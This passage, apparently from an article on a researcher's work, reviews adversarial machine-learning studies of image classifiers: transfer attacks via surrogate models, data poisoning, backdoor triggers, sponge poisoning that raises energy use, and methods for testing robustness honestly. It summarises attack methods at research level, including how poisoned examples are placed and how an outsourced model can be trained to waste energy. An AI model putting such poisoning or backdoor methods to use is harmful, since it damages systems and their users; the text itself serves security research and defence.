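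The attacks followed the same pattern. Each pixel could change by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. Against robust targets, robust surrogates raised the success rate by about 6 percentage points on average. In one case, an attack on a highly robust network succeeded 8.2% of the time with a robust surrogate and 0.5% with an ordinary one. Against an ordinary target, the robust surrogates did about 35 points worse than ordinary ones. This is good evidence for R on large networks. However, the results are averages over groups of models, so they don't show how well R would predict the result for a particular pair of models.

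Djilani and colleagues advise attackers to choose a surrogate according to how robust the target seems to be, which is close to what Demontis and colleagues had recommended for poisoning. This fits less well with the advice to use a smooth surrogate. Adversarial training smooths the loss, so the 2019 findings suggest that robust surrogates might work well against ordinary targets too. This isn't a clean test of those findings, though, because adversarial training also changes which features a network relies on and is a much stronger intervention than increasing an SVM's regularization. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) covers milder cases and gives a lower bound on transfer that rises with both the surrogate's smoothness and its gradient similarity to the target. A method that improves one at the expense of the other may therefore not help the attacker.

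A larger comparison had a different result for ordinary targets. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained robust versions of 36 ImageNet models and used eight surrogates, four robust and four ordinary, to make attacks. Ordinary targets kept 27% accuracy under attacks from robust surrogates and 33% under attacks from ordinary ones, so the robust surrogates were slightly better. Their advantage was much larger against robust targets, which kept 13% accuracy under attacks from robust surrogates and 48% under attacks from ordinary ones. Awad and colleagues used a different attack and let each pixel change four times as much as Djilani and colleagues did, which may account for the disagreement. Both groups found that robust surrogates work better against robust targets.

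Among defended models, more robust ones don't seem to make better surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) covers 68 defended models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. The correlation between a surrogate's robustness and the success of its attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. The paper concludes that there is no correlation, but with a range that wide, a moderate effect for some attacks remains possible.

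Two further results fit the idea that surrogate and target must respond to the same changes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns against surrogates that are sensitive to too many pixels, because the attack may then rely on pixels that the target smooths out or ignores. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks on images transferred between classifiers, while attacks on the networks' internal representations transferred little or not at all. R compares gradients over shared features, and two separately trained networks share their input pixels but not their internal features.

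*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) states that a full theory is still missing. It proposes attacking a varied set of surrogates at once and looking for changes that keep working when the model shifts a little. Like seeking a low V, this is meant to keep the attack from depending on the quirks of one surrogate. Demontis and colleagues had argued that a single, strongly regularized surrogate could achieve a similar effect with less computation.

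Even when an attack uses several surrogates, they still need to be a good match for the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports that a basic attack made on four convolutional networks together succeeded at least 99% of the time against those four. It succeeded only 32% of the time against a vision transformer, a network with a different design, and 21% against a defence that cleans up images before classifying them. These later studies all covered evasion of image classifiers, so they provide no evidence on the 2019 paper's findings about poisoning.

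## Later work on data poisoning and on testing robustness

After the 2019 paper on transferability, Demontis kept working on poisoning, usually with Cinà as first author. She also joined several studies, many with Pintor, on how far researchers can trust the usual tests of robustness.

### Cheap attacks, backdoors and energy use

Exact methods of computing poisoned examples were slow, and even the faster back-gradient method of 2017 took a lot of computation. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) asked whether such methods (the hammer) are needed to poison linear classifiers (the nut). Their shortcut never trains the target model. It uses only the data, and puts wrongly labelled examples where real examples of the other class are most common, so that no straight line can separate the two classes. The group calls this solution counter-intuitive because the exact method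 can put its examples somewhere quite different.

The main tests used pairs of handwritten digits and pairs of photographed objects, such as frogs and ships, with 300 or 400 clean training images. The shortcut did about as much damage as the exact method, and sometimes more when the target was weakly regularized. The group also timed both methods when poisoned images made up 20% of the training set. The shortcut's advantage was greatest for a logistic classifier of photographs, where it took 7 to 9 seconds and the exact method took between 6,386 and 17,789 seconds (almost five hours). For linear SVMs, the shortcut was only 6 to 17 times faster.

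The attack does not require the target's training data, because similar data is enough, but the group tested it only on linear classifiers. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), a paper by other researchers, examines how to stop the attack.

A backdoor is harder to plant than general errors, because the model has to learn the trigger and still perform its normal task. In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021) studied how much this difficulty depends on the model's complexity. They gave the backdoored training examples a weight, β, and raised it from 0, where the examples have no effect on training, to 1, where they count as much as clean ones. At each step they measured the loss on test images that carried the trigger, counting the attacker's label as correct. If this loss drops steeply as β rises, the model learns the backdoor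 easily. For simple classifiers, a designer can calculate the slope at β = 0 without training on poisoned data, and could use it to choose safer settings.

The group first tested linear classifiers and RBF SVMs on two-class image problems, usually with 10% of the training data poisoned. Strong regularization made the models learn the backdoor more slowly. It discourages the larger weights that a linear classifier needs to learn the trigger. With some settings, a classifier was accurate on clean images but mostly ignored the trigger. (One passage describes these safe settings as weakly regularized for linear classifiers, which contradicts the paper's other results and is probably a slip.) A larger or more visible trigger left fewer safe settings but is also easier for a defender to spot.

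The results for neural networks are less reassuring. The group poisoned 5% of the training data and trained two standard networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, for ten passes through the data. The trigger worked on 42% of test images with the smaller network and 72% with the larger one. After fifty passes, the figures were 53% and 81%. With 15% of the data poisoned, the trigger worked on at least 88% of test images in every case. Smaller networks and shorter training therefore made the backdoor less effective, but it remained a serious problem.

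Sponge poisoning makes a model use more energy without making it less accurate. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, which are very common in neural networks. In 2021 Shumailov and others showed that an attacker can cancel this saving with sponge examples, which are inputs crafted to produce few zeros, but the attacker has to keep making new ones and sending them to the model. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the attack to the training stage. A dishonest company that trains a model for a customer can train it to produce few zeros as well as to be accurate, so that every ordinary input takes more energy to process.

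The researchers divided the energy a chip uses with zero-skipping by the energy it would use without it, so a ratio of 1 means that zero-skipping saves nothing. For the larger of their two networks, trained on photographs of celebrities, the ratio rose from 0.63 to 0.98. Each prediction used 57% more energy, but accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, so a customer who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem. The effect was weaker elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, the smaller network used about 23% more energy and lost just over one percentage point of accuracy. It made little difference whether the attacker manipulated 5% or 15% of the training updates.

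These figures come from a simulator, so they are estimates of what would happen on a real chip. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) applies the same training method to models meant to run on devices, to look for evidence of the threat in real use.

Cinà and colleagues also tried to repair the models by rewarding zeros instead. The ratio of the larger celebrity network fell to 0.56, below its level before the attack, so the technique might also be useful for designing efficient networks. It worked badly on the larger traffic-sign network, whose ratio fell only from 0.96 to 0.91 while its accuracy dropped by three points. A proper repair also takes about as much computation as training a new model, and a customer who outsourced the training probably doesn't have the resources for that.

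### Which poisoning threats are realistic

The clearest statements of Demontis's views on poisoning are in two joint reviews. The longer one, *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), surveys more than 100 papers from 15 years of research. Demontis was its corresponding author, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2023.

The survey's classification begins with who trains the model. Users may train it from scratch on outside data, adapt an existing model with such data (fine-tuning), or pay someone else to train it. In the first two cases, the attacker tampers with the data. In the third, the attacker can control the training, but the model still has to pass the user's accuracy check. An attack meant to ruin accuracy would fail that check, while a backdoor or sponge attack could pass it.

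The survey divides attacks by aim into indiscriminate attacks (those on availability), targeted attacks on chosen inputs, and backdoors. It sorts more than 70 defences into six groups.

| Defence | What the defender does | Attacks it can address |
|---|---|---|
| Training data sanitization | Removes suspicious examples before training | All three types |
| Robust training | Limits the influence of any one example | All three types |
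| Model inspection | Checks a finished model for signs of tampering | Targeted and backdoor |
| Model sanitization | Cleans the model, for example by retraining or removing parts of it | Targeted and backdoor |
| Trigger reconstruction | Works out what the trigger looks like | Backdoor |
| Test data sanitization | Filters or cleans inputs while the model is in use | Backdoor, perhaps targeted |

Researchers had tested about fifty defences against backdoors whose trigger is a small patch on the image, but only eleven against triggers that look natural, such as a pair of sunglasses. They had tested none against optimised indiscriminate attacks that leave all the labels correct, and few against an attacker who knows the defence and tries to get round it.

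Cinà and colleagues also argue that many published attacks assume too much. Two methods for poisoning deep networks need control of almost the entire training set, and the group finds it unsurprising that such attacks work. In other studies, researchers design an attack for one test image and then measure its success on that same image. The attack might fail on the slightly different pictures a real camera would take. The group accepts extreme assumptions as a way to find a system's limits. To judge the real danger, though, they want researchers to test attacks on real applications and to assume that the attacker controls little of the data, knows little about the target and faces an active defender.

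Some of Demontis's own experiments don't meet this standard. The timing tests in *The Hammer and the Nut* used 20% poisoned data, which is above the survey's 10% limit for a small share. Sponge poisoning requires some control over the training process, although a few manipulated updates are enough. Simple backdoors with a fixed trigger are more realistic, because they require little computation and almost no knowledge of the model.

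The shorter review, from 2022, has the subtitle "Are We There Yet?", and Cinà and colleagues answer that "we are not there yet". A suitable defence may stop crude attacks on large networks, and stealthier attacks often need too much computation. But few researchers have tested defences against well-informed attackers, so nobody knows how well they work. The group recommends combining defences with ordinary security measures, such as restricting who can change the training data, monitoring the system and recording who changed what.

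They do regard poisoning as a real threat. They cite a 2020 survey in which companies feared it more than any other attack on machine learning. They also cite two incidents: Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned offensive statements from its users, and extremists submitted mislabelled photographs to manipulate Google's image search. These incidents are good evidence that people tamper with training data, but they involved ordinary messages and false labels, so they provide little evidence about the danger from the optimised attacks that most of the literature covers.

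Demontis also co-authored *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations* (2023), a survey of attackers' use of AI.

### Why a failed attack can make a weak model look robust

A robustness test overestimates a model's robustness when the attack it uses is faulty. Suppose small changes could fool a model on 90 of 100 images, but a faulty attack finds such changes for only 30. The tester will report 70% accuracy under attack, when the true figure is 10%.

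Researchers often overestimate how robust their defences are. Even after guidelines on how to test defences had been published, researchers found that 13 new defences were less robust than their inventors had reported. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) treated the problem like debugging software. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, they described six ways a gradient-based attack can fail and proposed an automatic check for each.

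| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model gives no usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the gradient of that part with an approximation |
| Randomness makes the gradient uninformative | Tiny random changes to the input alter the loss by 10% or more on average | Average over many random variations |
| The program discards a successful result | The attack succeeded along the way, but its final output doesn't fool the model | Keep the best result |
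| The attack stops too early | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack ignores part of the defence | It fools a simplified copy but not the real model | Attack the complete defence |
| The attack gets stuck | It fails even with no limit on the size of the change | Use a different loss |

The third and sixth failures were new discoveries. The third affected a standard attack in the four most popular Python libraries for making adversarial examples. The check for the sixth works because an attacker with no limit could replace the image with one from another class. A successful change therefore always exists, and an attack that can't find one is faulty. The fifth failure is a case of poor transfer, because a tester who leaves out an awkward part of the defence is attacking a surrogate.

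Testers make the first two checks on a small sample before running the full attack, since either problem would make it pointless. They make the next three afterwards, and the last if the attack still fails for no apparent reason. Some remedies, such as keeping the best result, are easy to automate, but designing an attack for an unusual defence or finding a better loss still takes an expert.

Pintor and colleagues used the checks to re-evaluate seven defences and six image classifiers from a widely used benchmark. They concluded that claims about the six classifiers' robustness might be unreliable. They also tested malware detectors and a system that recognises spoken keywords. The group warns that passing all six checks doesn't prove a model robust, because a better attack may still exist.

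They ran these experiments with SecML, a Python library for secure and explainable machine learning that Melis, Demontis, Pintor, Sotgiu and Biggio released in 2019. SecML also contains poisoning attacks on SVM, logistic and ridge classifiers. The slow, exact attacks in *The Hammer and the Nut* came from this library.

### Ranking and tuning attacks

A tester also has to choose among many attacks. Inventors of new attacks usually report that theirs beat the older ones, but they use different models, settings and amounts of computation. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 20 attacks under the same conditions. They included every version they could find in popular libraries or from the original inventors, 102 in total. Each version had the same maximum number of queries to the model, and the benchmark always kept the best result, which avoids the third failure above.

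For every image, the researchers recorded the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found. Together, these changes stand in for a perfect attack, and each real attack receives a score for how close it comes:

score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's accuracy on unmodified images, and ε₀ is the size of change at which the combined attack fools the model every time. A is the area under the curve that shows how accuracy falls as the permitted change grows, and A* is the same area for the combined attack. A score of 1 means the attack did as well as all the others put together.

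For example, suppose a model classifies two images correctly and the smallest known changes that fool it have sizes 1 and 3. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 3 and A* is 2. An attack that needs changes of 2 and 3 has an area of 2.5, so its score is (3 − 2.5) / (3 − 2) = 0.5. The final ranking uses the average score over several models, because an attack may suit one model especially well.

Only a few attacks did better than all their competitors. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, and different versions of the same attack sometimes gave very different results. A tester who uses a poor version of a good attack can therefore overestimate a model's robustness. The score has a similar weakness, since it compares each attack only with the others in the benchmark. If they all fail against a defence for the same reason, even though the model isn't robust, the best of them will still score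 well.

Even a good attack needs suitable settings, so Demontis and colleagues worked on choosing them for the fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack, which looks for the smallest change to an input that fools a model. FMN alternates between improving the change and adjusting the limit on its size. *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) describes a version in which the tester can swap the loss, the method for updating the change and the schedule for the step size. An automatic search then finds the best combination for each model.

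The fuller study, *HO-FMN* (2024), uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next settings to try based on the results so far. The tuned attack was competitive with existing ones. It also gives the whole curve of accuracy against size of change, whereas many tests measure accuracy at only one size. The experiments covered only attacks that limit how much each pixel can change. *HO-FMN* leaves other kinds of limit to future work, and tuning more settings would make the search slower.

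Demontis has also applied this concern with fair testing to adversarial pruning, which aims to shrink neural networks without losing robustness. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) found that the methods' complexity and the limited existing experiments made the methods hard to compare fairly. They classified the methods by when each one prunes the network and how it chooses which parts to remove. They then retested existing methods on a common benchmark to look for features that the best ones share and problems that many have. The benchmark is public, and other researchers can add their own methods to it.
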